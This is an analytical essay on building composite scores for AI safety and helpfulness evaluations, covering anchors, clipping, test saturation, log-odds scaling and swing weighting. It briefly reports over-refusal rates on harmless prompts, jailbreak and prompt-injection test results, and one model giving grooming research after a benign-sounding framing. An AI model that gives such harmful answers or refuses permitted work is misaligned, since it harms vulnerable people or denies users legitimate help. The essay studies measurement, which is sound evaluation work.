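For their internal composite, the Beam developers use other models as anchors instead of people. On each test, the lower reference is the score of a model they want to match or beat, and the upper reference is the score of a stronger model they currently target. They average the rescaled scores within categories such as instruction following and safety, then average the categories with equal weight. They leave rescaled scores below 0 or above 1 unchanged.

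Reflection replaced the upper references with stronger models during development, so the report warns that totals are directly comparable only if they use the same references.

Raising a target also lowers the value of each point on that measure. If the evaluator of models A to D raised the upper helpfulness anchor from 90 to 100, the helpfulness anchors would be 60 points apart, and one harmlessness point would be worth 6 helpfulness points instead of 5. C would move ahead of B, 0.517 to 0.500. The same gain in helpfulness would add less to the combined score than before, even though an evaluator might raise the target to push developers towards more helpful models.

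A safety test gets a much larger weight if the two reference models score almost the same on it. With reference scores of 95 and 96, each harmlessness point would add a full unit to the rescaled score. Such a small difference is also hard to measure, and a slight error in either score can change the weight considerably. Reflection's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty because they treat the reference scores as fixed, as the report says.

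Even in the four-model example, where the harmlessness anchors are 10 points apart, a one-point error in the lower anchor can change how B and C rank. Setting it at 91 instead of 90 would raise the exchange rate to 5.56 and put C ahead of B, while setting it at 89 would lower the rate to 4.55 and put B ahead.

### Clipping scores outside the anchors

Many evaluators clip their scores, which means replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a capped version of the human-normalized score:

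$$\text{CHNS} = \max\{\min\{\text{HNS}, 1\}, 0\}$$

The cap prevents a few enormous results from dominating the average. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses a cap for a different reason. It checks whether models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, in order to study misbehavior, keep the abilities of the original model. It divides each model's accuracy by the original's and caps the result at 1, so a model gets no bonus for exceeding the original.

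Clipping can change a ranking, as Hugging Face's own example of chance correction shows. Model A scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. (These are not the models A and B from the table above.) The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. According to the announcement, the new method puts B ahead, with an average of 5 against almost 0 for A. B leads only because the leaderboard set scores below chance to 0. Without that clipping, the corrected two-option scores would be 4 for A and −20 for B, and A would lead with an average of 2 against −5.

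Hugging Face's reason for clipping was that a score of 40 on a two-option test is an unlucky guess. This is plausible if the test is short. With 1,000 questions, luck would almost never produce such a low score, so something else must be wrong, perhaps a fault in how the evaluator extracts the answers. Clipping also inflates the average score of models that guess, because it raises below-chance scores to 0 and leaves above-chance scores unchanged. On a two-option test with 100 questions, random guessing would average about 4 points after correction and clipping, instead of 0.

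*Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which tests language models on games with hidden information, keeps negative scores. Its scale runs from a simple "floor agent" to an ideal player, so a negative score means that a model plays worse than the floor agent.

In the five-model example, clipping raises model E's harmlessness from −3 to 0 and its composite from −1.35 to 0.15. E still comes last, but its 40% rate of unsafe answers now gets the same score as a 10% rate would. That seems a strong reason not to clip harmlessness at the lower end. An evaluator reluctant to publish a composite of −1.35 could print the raw harmlessness score next to it.

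### What could anchor a harmlessness score

A chance level makes sense as a lower anchor because it is the score of a model with no ability. Harmlessness has no clear counterpart, because a model with no ability can score 100 by refusing every request. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, mentions a pilot study in which some image-processing models were "safe by accident" because they did not understand what the user wanted. If the score of a model that refuses everything were the lower anchor for harmlessness, both anchors would be 100 and the formula would divide by zero. The same model's helpfulness score would be near 0, which would make a reasonable lower anchor for helpfulness.

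A model without safety training could supply the lower anchor instead. *AILuminate* included OLMo v1.0, an older model with less safety training, as a control to show how difficult its prompts are. The rescaled score would then measure how much safer a model is than one without safety training, but that difference may be large. If the model without safety training scored 60, models A to D would have rescaled harmlessness scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and most of each score would reflect progress that all four had made.

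A maximum tolerated harm rate is a stricter baseline. AILuminate gives its top grade, "Excellent", only to systems with at most 0.1% unsafe answers, which no system had achieved when the benchmark came out. The other grades depend on the ratio of a system's unsafe answer rate to that of a reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", below 1.5 is "Good", below 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". The reference is the weaker of the two best systems that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights.

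If 4% of the reference system's answers were unsafe, D would be "Very Good", B and C "Good", A "Fair" and E "Poor". AILuminate's makers expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard for every model. At a reference rate of 2%, D would drop to "Good", B and C to "Fair", and A to "Poor", although none of the models had changed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps these thresholds and applies one fixed reference rate to both ordinary prompts and attacks, so the two grades are comparable.

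Expert humans could provide the upper anchor. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) shows how such a comparison might work, though it measured quality, not harm. Raters scored an AI system and human audiologists on the same 58 simulated cases. For taking a patient's hearing history, the humans received nine very low ratings and the AI received one. For harmlessness, pharmacists or crisis counselors could answer the test prompts, and the same judge could mark their answers and the models'. If the judge flagged 3% of the experts' answers as harmful, 97 might be a more realistic upper anchor than 100.

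These choices lead to very different rankings of models A to D. In the following table, the helpfulness anchors stay at 40 and 90, both weights are 0.5, and there is no clipping.

| Harmlessness anchors | Possible meaning | Helpfulness points per harmlessness point | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 100 | Model without safety training; no unsafe answers | 1.25 | A, B, C, D |
| 90 and 100 | 10% unsafe answers tolerated; none | 5 | A, then B and C tied, D |
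| 90 and 97 | 10% tolerated; expert humans | 7.14 | C, A, D, B |
| 96 and 100 | 4% tolerated; none | 12.5 | D, C, B, A |

Clipping negative scores to 0 would undo the strictness of the last row. Models A and B, which exceed the tolerated 4%, would both get 0 for harmlessness. The order would become A, D, C, B, with A, the least harmless of the four, moving from last place to first.

Testing can show how often an untrained model or a pharmacist gives an unsafe answer, but not how much the distance between two anchors should count. If the anchors are 90 and 100 for safety and 40 and 90 for helpfulness, equal weights make going from 10% unsafe answers to none count as much as raising helpfulness from 40 to 90. An evaluator who disagrees can move the anchors, or keep them and set weights to suit those ranges. Either way, the evaluator is making a value judgment about how much helpfulness to give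 up for fewer unsafe answers.

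## What happens when a test is too easy or too hard

Fixed anchors keep new models from changing the scale, but as models improve, nearly all of them may do well on a test. Their scores then bunch near the top, which evaluators call saturation. A very hard test has a floor effect, where nearly all scores are close to the bottom. In both cases the test hardly separates the models, so it adds little to the differences between their composite scores. Its nominal weight and exchange rate stay the same, but its effective weight falls.

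### Weight lost at the ceiling

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness scores have equal nominal weights and are uncorrelated. Each criterion's effective weight is then its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the standard deviation is 10 points for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, helpfulness has an effective weight of 100/(100 + 25), or 80%.

If the helpfulness test becomes easy for all the models, its standard deviation might fall to 2 points while harmlessness stays at 5. The effective weight of helpfulness then drops to 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, and that of harmlessness rises from 20% to 86%, even though the harmlessness test hasn't changed. The drop is steep because the weights depend on variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the harmlessness test had saturated instead, with its standard deviation falling from 5 to 1 while helpfulness stayed at 10, the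 effective weight of harmlessness would have fallen from 20% to 1%.

Scores that all lie within an interval of width $R$ have a standard deviation of at most $R/2$, so if every model scores at least 96 out of 100, the standard deviation is at most 2 points. The same limit applies if no model scores above 4.

HELM Safety gives each of its five tests a nominal weight of 20%, but HarmBench accounted for about 80% of GPT-5's lead over Grok-4. GPT-5's average was about 0.14 higher, and HarmBench contributed (0.97 − 0.40)/5 = 0.114 of that. The other four tests added little because both models scored high on them.

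### Noise that rescaling magnifies

Min-max scaling gives a bunched test its full range back, but it stretches random error along with any real differences. Suppose several models take a harmlessness test with 400 prompts, and their pass rates run from 98% to 99.5%. The standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, which measures how much the rate would typically vary from one random set of prompts to another, is

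$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for the model at 98% is 0.7 percentage points. The observed scores span 1.5 points, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 makes one standard error almost half of the scale.

The worst model failed on 8 prompts and the best on 2, so six answers separate a normalized score of 0 from a score of 1. If the helpfulness scores spanned 30 points, as they do for models A to D, one more safe answer would make up for losing 5 points of helpfulness under equal weights.

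The range could be entirely due to chance. If four models all had a true pass rate of 98.75%, the best and worst observed rates would still differ by about 1.1 points on average. Min-max scaling would give the worst a 0 and the best a 1. Z-scores have the same problem because they divide by a standard deviation that is mostly noise. A fixed scale from 90 to 100 would keep the 1.5-point range at 0.15, which limits the noise but leaves the test with little effective weight.

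Measures of a test's quality can also hide the problem if they depend on the observed range. *Benchmark Health Index* uses one such indicator, the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of that range. For the 400-prompt test, that threshold is 0.03 points and one answer is worth 0.25 points, so every difference would count as real. HumanEval, an older coding test, gets a perfect 1.0 on this indicator, based on just four models, although it ranks 113th of 158 overall. The index's second indicator does detect bunching because it measures the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles in raw points.

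### Saturated safety tests

Developers now acknowledge that some of their safety tests are saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, says that recent models score nearly perfectly on its standard test of requests for prohibited content. The test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes", so OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results and introduced a harder test.

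OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two tests of prompt injection because recent models had scored at or near the maximum on them. Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in material such as a web page. On a newer test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share reached 99.99% on a related test in which users try to override higher-priority instructions.

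Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares five models on harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), their harmlessness scores range from 96.34 to 97.46, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. Although these scores are close together, the stated margins of error are between 0.13 and 0.21 points, so the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be noise. Claude Opus 5 gives a harmful answer to 3.66% of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.54%, so the newer model's failure rate is 44% higher.

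This overall score is itself a composite that pools prompts from 16 policy areas. Opus 5's lower score came mainly from answers about illegal substances and disordered eating. An area where every model gave only safe answers would add nothing to the differences between models' scores, however many prompts it had. Child safety is close to this. When Anthropic tested it separately, four of the five models scored 100% and the fifth scored 99.95%.

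Models with similar safety scores can still differ in how often they refuse harmless prompts, but the size of the difference depends on the test. The five Claude models refused between 0.01% and 0.59% of Anthropic's harmless but sensitive prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new prompts for its tests, found that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of harmless borderline prompts. Adding the two percentages would rank these Qwen models mostly by how rarely they refuse harmless requests.

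Some tests related to honesty are far from saturated. *Benchmark Health Index* reports a 46-point gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 14 points on MMLU-Pro. In a raw average of the two, SimpleQA would have roughly ten times the variance of MMLU-Pro. The GPT-5 system card shows a similar spread in the rate of false answers on SimpleQA, from 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini to 75% for o4-mini.

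These developers report the tests separately in their system cards, and OpenAI dropped or replaced the saturated ones. None of the developers changed the weights of a composite in response. HELM Safety's 2025 average for GPT-5 still weighted its tests equally.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They compare the scores of the best and fifth-best models, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error of the difference:

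$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}}$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to 0 if the gap between them is large compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. $S$ can also be high when the models are all stuck at a low level of performance. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for benchmarks where the models are also near the ceiling, though they concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

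The count of 29 depends heavily on one setting. The formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, which treats 400 prompts as 20, so that very large tests do not get extremely small standard errors. If the best and fifth-best scores on the 400-prompt test were 99.5% and 98%, the index would be 0.83. With the actual number of prompts, it would be 0.03, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index for their data using the actual number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks remained in the same category. Their data therefore support the ranking of benchmarks by saturation better than the count of saturated benchmarks.

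Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how saturation is calculated. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion.

### Harder tests and more prompts

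A harder test can restore the spread, but it may also take over the composite. Anthropic measures how models respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm with single prompts and with longer simulated conversations. These are the scores without a system prompt:

| Model | Single prompts, % safe | Conversations, % appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28 | 69 ± 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80 | 63 ± 10 |
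| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28 | 61 ± 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34 | 58 ± 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67 | 54 ± 14 |

If an evaluator averaged the two columns with equal weights, the effective weights would be about −3% for single prompts and 103% for conversations, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on the harder test. Claude Mythos 5 would come last despite having the best single-prompt score. The conversation scores are also much less precise. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is about 17 points, which is larger than the 15-point difference itself. Noise could therefore explain much of the ranking.

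Replacing a test also makes it harder to follow progress over time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98.76 for harmlessness in Anthropic's 2025 system card, higher than any of the five newer models scored without a system prompt. The lower scores don't show that the newer models are less safe, because the earlier test was only in English and Anthropic has since updated its prompts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had already added harder tests of the model's safeguards.

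How the developer selects the new prompts can affect the ranking too. OpenAI built its harder set from cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. For a separate jailbreak test, it used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it states in its system card that it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A new model could do better on such a set simply because its weaknesses differ from those the set was built to find. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by taking half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacker it did not use in training, but those prompts still target older models.

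Adding prompts of the same difficulty avoids this bias. It reduces the noise but leaves the scores bunched together, so the test keeps its low effective weight in a raw total. The number of prompts needed also grows as failures get rarer. An evaluator needs about 1,130 independent prompts per model for the difference between 98% and 99% to equal 1.96 standard errors. For 99.8% and 99.9%, where one model again fails twice as often as the other, the number is about 11,500.

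### Scoring on the log-odds scale

An evaluator can keep the test and change the scale instead. The odds of a safe answer are the probability of a safe answer divided by the probability of an unsafe one, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When a model's score rises from 98% to 99%, its failures halve and its log-odds rise from 3.89 to 4.60. A model at 50% would have to reach 67% for the same gain in log-odds. The log-odds scale stretches both ends of the percentage range, so it also works for tests that are too hard, where going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 98% to 99%.

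Across models A to D, the standard deviations of helpfulness and harmlessness are 11.2 and 1.6 points on the raw scale, but 0.52 and 0.45 in log-odds. With weights of one half, the composite scores are 2.07 for A, 1.95 for D, 1.94 for C and 1.90 for B. Model D moves from last place in the raw totals to second. Adding model E would not change any of these numbers.

The scale has no finite value for a perfect score, such as the 100% results on child safety. A common workaround is to add half a success and half a failure before taking the logarithm. A model that passes all 400 prompts then gets 6.7, and one that passes all 2,000 prompts of a longer test gets 8.3. The longer test thus gives a higher score even if both models are equally safe.

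Log-odds also stretch noise. The standard error of the log-odds is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

With 400 prompts, the standard error of a log-odds score is 0.10 for a model scoring 50%, 0.36 at 98% and 0.71 at 99.5%. Converting scores to log-odds gives differences near the ceiling more weight but adds no evidence that they are real.

Using the log-odds scale also involves a value judgment, because halving a low failure rate adds about the same number of points whatever the starting rate. Going from 2% to 1% prevents 100 unsafe answers in 10,000, while going from 0.02% to 0.01% prevents one. If every unsafe answer does the same amount of harm, the raw scale measures the benefit correctly and the log-odds scale exaggerates it for the safer model.

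### Estimating difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory is a more elaborate way to handle bunched scores. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that a plain average treats all questions as interchangeable, although they differ in difficulty and in how much they reveal about ability. Item response theory estimates both properties from the answers. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer depends on the model's ability, which it places on a log-odds scale.

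The same idea works when only the total score on each benchmark is available. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fit one curve per benchmark:

$$f_i(\theta) = \Phi\big(a_i(\theta-b_i)\big)$$

A model with ability $\theta$ has an expected score of $f_i(\theta)$ on benchmark $i$. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and the discrimination $a_i$ determines how steeply the curve rises there. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the curves from the models' abilities and estimating the abilities from the curves.

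According to Lin and Lin, the "Rosetta Stone" method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability, also estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. Both methods can work with incomplete scores, so models don't all have to take the same tests.

Three invented tests with a discrimination of 1 show how the curve accounts for ceilings and floors:

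| Test | Difficulty | Score at ability 0 | Score at ability 1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2.1 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.3 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.1 |

The difference in ability is the same in each row. A plain average of the three tests would depend almost entirely on the medium one. The fitted curves instead convert a 2.1-point gap near the ceiling or floor into the same ability difference as a 38.3-point gap in the middle.

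This does not restore the easy test's influence on strong models. Lin and Lin choose the ability that minimizes the squared gaps between actual and expected scores, and where a curve is nearly flat, models of different abilities have nearly the same expected score. If the scores are equally noisy, a test's influence on the estimate is proportional to the squared slope of its curve. The medium test counts about 40 times as much as the easy one for a model with an ability of 0, but the easy test counts about 500 times as much as the medium one for a model with an ability of −2. One reason to keep saturated tests is therefore that they can still separate weaker models that all score near zero on harder tests.

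Lin and Lin tested how well their rankings predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit, using scores that developers had reported on 148 benchmarks. Among models with at least three scores from a curated set of ten benchmarks, using all the available benchmarks instead of those ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. A plain average of standardized scores did almost as well with the full set (0.827), and a simpler linear model did slightly better (0.849). The curve-fitting stops after six rounds, and predictions got worse when Lin and Lin continued to 48.

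A single ability scale also cannot describe models that rank differently on helpfulness and harmlessness. Because every curve rises with ability, the models' expected scores fall in the same order on every test, as Lin and Lin acknowledge. Models A to D have opposite orders on the two criteria, so an evaluator would have to estimate helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then choose weights for the two estimates.

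The usual statistical models also make a demanding assumption, that answers to different questions are unrelated once ability is taken into account. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found associations between answers that remained under every model structure tested. Many entries were also modified versions of a few base models, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. A structure with one general ability and a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than general ability alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Safety leaderboards have far fewer models, and Federiakin notes that such methods are generally infeasible for a benchmark that tests only one or a few models.

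### Whether a solved problem should keep its weight

The case for letting a saturated test lose its effective weight is that buyers have little reason to choose between models based on nearly identical scores, as when four models all score 98 on harmlessness. Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation on a valid test can be desirable because it may show that models have mastered the task. On this view, restoring the test's old share of the variance would reward differences too small to matter.

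Small differences in harmlessness scores can correspond to large differences in harm. In OpenAI's jailbreak test with prompts about violence, gpt-5-thinking answered 99.9% of prompts safely and o3 answered 99.2% safely. The gap is only 0.7 points, but o3 gave about eight times as many unsafe answers. (Because of rounding, the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 17.) Over a million such attempts, these rates would mean about 1,000 unsafe answers from gpt-5-thinking and 8,000 from o3. In a raw composite with equal weights, a 0.7-point lead in helpfulness would cancel o3's deficit.

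The ratio alone isn't enough to judge the gap either. Failure rates of 0.001% and 0.008% also differ by a factor of eight, but over a million attempts the difference is only 70 unsafe answers. Their importance depends on how serious they are. Seventy rude replies might be negligible, but 70 usable sets of weapon instructions would not be. An evaluator who thinks the 7,000 extra failures matter more than 0.7 points of helpfulness should give harmlessness more weight. If its nominal weight were 20 times that of helpfulness, it would take 14 points of helpfulness to offset the same 0.7-point gap in harmlessness.

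Anthropic's child-safety results also weaken the argument for letting the weight fall, because they are evidence that a solved test doesn't mean a solved problem. The models with perfect scores on single prompts responded appropriately in only 86% to 89% of longer conversations without a system prompt. In one case, Claude Opus 5 accepted a benign explanation and gave detailed research on how abusers groom children. A low effective weight for the single-prompt test is reasonable if the composite also includes the longer conversations, but not if that test is its only measure of child safety.

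*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, suggests that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter even if it no longer ranks models reliably. For example, a saturated safety test could set a minimum score that every model must reach, and harder tests could rank the models that pass. The filter would catch a new model that had become much less safe, but passing it would not prove that a model was safe. Even a model with no failures on 400 independent prompts could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%, at the 95% confidence level.

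## Asking people for weights: swing weighting and its errors

Evaluators often set the weights in a composite score by asking a panel how important each criterion is. The question "How important is harmlessness?" has no definite answer, because it doesn't specify how large a difference in harmlessness is at stake. A panelist who compares a model that gives out bomb-making instructions with one that refuses will rate harmlessness far above helpfulness. The same panelist might choose the more helpful of two models that score 97 and 98 on harmlessness, without changing their view of what a harmlessness point is worth.

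### Why a weight needs a range

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, use a choice of apartments to show why weights must change when the scales change. A tenant values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If the scoring scales award 10 points for the $20 and 50 points for the 10 miles, rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two changes to count equally. If the analyst then shortens the distance scale so that those 10 miles cover all of it and earn 100 points, rent needs ten times the weight, although the tenant's preferences are the same.

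In general, let $v_i$ be the value of one raw point on criterion $i$ and $R_i$ the range of its scores. After min-max scaling, the weights that match these values are

$$w_i = \frac{v_iR_i}{\sum_j v_jR_j}$$

The product $v_iR_i$ is the value of the swing from the worst level to the best. If a criterion's range doubles, its weight has to double relative to the others. People who keep the same weight whatever the range show range insensitivity. Baron (2000) notes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney called this "the most common critical mistake".

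### Swing weighting step by step

In swing weighting, people compare stated changes, so they don't have to guess what "important" refers to. Suppose a panel values one harmlessness point as much as 8 helpfulness points. The panelists may never have put this into numbers, but their answers about models A to D would show it. The first four steps below follow Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*.

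1. Fix the worst and best levels. For models A to D, they are 50 and 80 for helpfulness, and 94 and 98 for harmlessness.
2. Rank the swings. The panel imagines a model stuck at the worst level on both criteria and chooses which one to raise to its best level first. The 4 harmlessness points are worth 4 × 8 = 32 helpfulness points, and the helpfulness swing is worth 30, so the panel chooses harmlessness.
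3. Rate the swings against the largest. Harmlessness gets 100, and helpfulness gets 30/32 of that, or about 94.
4. Divide by the total. The weights are 100/194 = 0.52 for harmlessness and 94/194 = 0.48 for helpfulness.
5. Check the result with a direct trade-off. The evaluator asks what harmlessness score would make a model with 50 on helpfulness exactly as good as model A, which has 80 and 94. The weights imply 94 + 30/8 = 97.75. If the panel says 96, it is valuing a harmlessness point at 15 helpfulness points, and it should go back over both answers.

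With these weights, the min-max composites are 0.55 for C, 0.52 for D, 0.48 for A and 0.45 for B. The order C, D, A, B holds for any exchange rate between 7.5 and 10, so the panel could have given helpfulness any rating between 75 and 100 in step 3 without changing the order.

Adding model E widens the harmlessness swing to 38 points, which are worth 304 helpfulness points, while the helpfulness swing stays at 30. To keep the first four models in the order C, D, A, B, the weights have to become 0.91 for harmlessness and 0.09 for helpfulness. If the panel leaves them at 0.52 and 0.48, their order becomes A, B, C, D. A harmlessness point then counts for only 0.84 helpfulness points, about a tenth of what the panel thinks it is worth.

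An evaluator who knows the panel's exchange rate can avoid all this by applying it to the raw scores. Multiplying harmlessness by eight and adding helpfulness gives 836 for C, 834 for D, 832 for A, 830 for B and 535 for E, and the formula has no range to update. But the rate is hard to get. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe trade-off questions as sometimes complex, often hard to understand and seldom realistic, whereas almost anyone can say which criterion matters more.

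### Experiments on range insensitivity

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust their weights when a range changes. In their first experiment, 20 psychology students evaluated apartments and sites for a natural gas plant, with five options and six attributes in each task. The students gave the least important attribute 10 points and the others proportionally more. They then repeated both tasks with a different range on one attribute. For instance, the highest number of break-ins per year fell from 20 to 15 for some students and rose from 15 to 20 for others.

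The students were explicitly told to take ranges into account, but only 19 of their 40 new weights moved in the right direction. Most of those moved too little, and only one was correct. The required changes were small, usually 5% to 15%, so ordinary inconsistency could have hidden some real adjustment.

The second experiment removed that excuse. The students saw three cars with fuel economies of 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon, and were given weights of two thirds for fuel economy and one third for how heavy the car was. They were then told that someone had "discovered a way to double gas mileage". The cars now got 20, 40 and 60 miles per gallon, but their rescaled scores stayed at 0, 50 and 100, so the weight of fuel economy should have risen to 0.8. One group of 34 students had the option of answering that nothing should change. In that group, 24 chose this answer and five gave the correct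 weights. A second group, whose instructions said that a change was needed, did worse, and 14 of its students changed the weights in the wrong direction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that the wording confused them.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people do adjust, but by too little. The error was larger when people stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers used a regression procedure to estimate the weights. To measure the error, von Nitzsch and Weber introduced the range sensitivity index. Write $o = w/(1-w)$ for a criterion's weight divided by the combined weight of all the others. Then

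$$\text{RSI} = \frac{o_{\text{new}} - o_{\text{old}}}{o_{\text{ideal}} - o_{\text{old}}}$$

where "old" is the weight before the range changed, "new" is the weight people gave afterwards, and "ideal" is the weight they should have given. The index is 0 if they made no adjustment and 1 if they adjusted fully. Its values in the 1993 study ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, according to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Monat also lists a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler that arrived at the same mean.

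The way people are asked for weights strongly affects how well those weights adjust to attribute ranges. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. According to Baron, people weighted a job's starting salary, which ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and its vacation days, which ranged either from 10 to 20 or from 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range should have doubled the weight of vacation relative to salary, but it had almost no effect when people rated importance directly. Swing weights came much closer to the required change, as did direct trade-offs, in which people adjusted one value until two options were equally good. Monat gives a range sensitivity index of 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that the more a task forces people to compare values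 across attributes, the more they notice ranges.

Applying these numbers to models A to E makes swing weighting look less reliable than the numbers alone suggest. The following table starts from the panel's weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and shows what happens when E is added and the panel adjusts its weights as much as people did in these studies.

| Range sensitivity index | New harmlessness weight | Helpfulness points per harmlessness point | Order of A to D |
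|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.52 | 0.84 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.12 (direct ratings) | 0.68 | 1.7 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.34 (mean of the 1993 study) | 0.81 | 3.3 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.62 (swing weights) | 0.87 | 5.3 | A, C, B, D |
| 0.78 (best trade-off result) | 0.89 | 6.4 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 (full adjustment) | 0.91 | 8 | C, D, A, B |

The panel would need an index of at least 0.82 to put C back in first place and 0.94 to restore the whole order. Even the best result in Fischer's experiments falls short, although its weight of 0.89 differs from the correct one by only 0.02. The comparison is rough, because E makes the harmlessness range 9.5 times as wide, while Fischer's vacation range only doubled. People might be less likely to overlook such a large change, or less likely to adjust their weights enough to match it.

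Insensitivity often does no harm. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. But the correct weights had hardly changed in that experiment, and the options were presumably less closely matched than models A to D.

### Trade-offs inferred from ratings

Instead of asking people for weights, researchers can ask them to rate whole options and calculate the exchange rate from the ratings. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron tried this in 1991 with options that varied on two attributes. In five of six experiments, the range of the attributes had no effect. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't connect to anything they knew.

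Monat counts this study among those in which people failed to take ranges into account. In Baron's own account, however, the insensitivity to range was a success, because he and Beattie were measuring how much of one attribute makes up for a change in the other. That rate should stay the same when the range changes, just as the panel's rate should stay at 8 when model E is added. The result gave Baron and Beattie hope that ratings could measure trade-offs reliably.

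Later results were less encouraging. Mellers and Cooke (1994) did find range effects, even for a concrete attribute like an apartment's distance from campus. Baron found that the size of the numbers matters too. In one experiment, 53 people said how much they would pay for a shorter trip to the shop. They valued an hour at about $16 when buying a $90 CD player and at about $29 when buying a $270 television. They seem to have judged the money as a proportion of the price.

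A panel that thinks in proportions could have similar trouble with harmlessness. Going from model A to model D cuts unsafe answers by two thirds, from 6% to 2%, but raises safe answers by only about 4%, from 94% to 98%. Both describe the same swing, but the first makes it sound much larger. Showing panelists the counts, 60 and 20 unsafe answers in 1,000 prompts, would at least mean they all judge the same description.

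People can also be nearly indifferent to the amount of harm. Baron cites a 1995 study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people were willing to pay only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. Answers like these can't be extrapolated, because the implied price of each unit of safety depends almost entirely on the number of units in the question.

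Consistency checks can help people correct errors in their judgments. Baron asked 63 people to compare the side effects of medical treatments, such as nausea and fatigue. One question compared a milder condition with a worse one, and another compared half as much of the milder condition, either half the time or half the probability, with the same worse one. The second answer should have been half the first, but on average it was 0.526 times the first. When answers were inconsistent, the program required participants to fix the inconsistency but let them choose which answers to change. Afterwards the ratio was 0.505, statistically indistinguishable from one half.

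The same check would work for a harmlessness panel. If raising harmlessness from 94 to 98 is worth 32 helpfulness points, raising it from 96 to 98 should be worth about 16, unless the panel has a reason to value the last two points differently. A panel that gives 30 for both has not taken the size of the range into account.

### How far the methods agree

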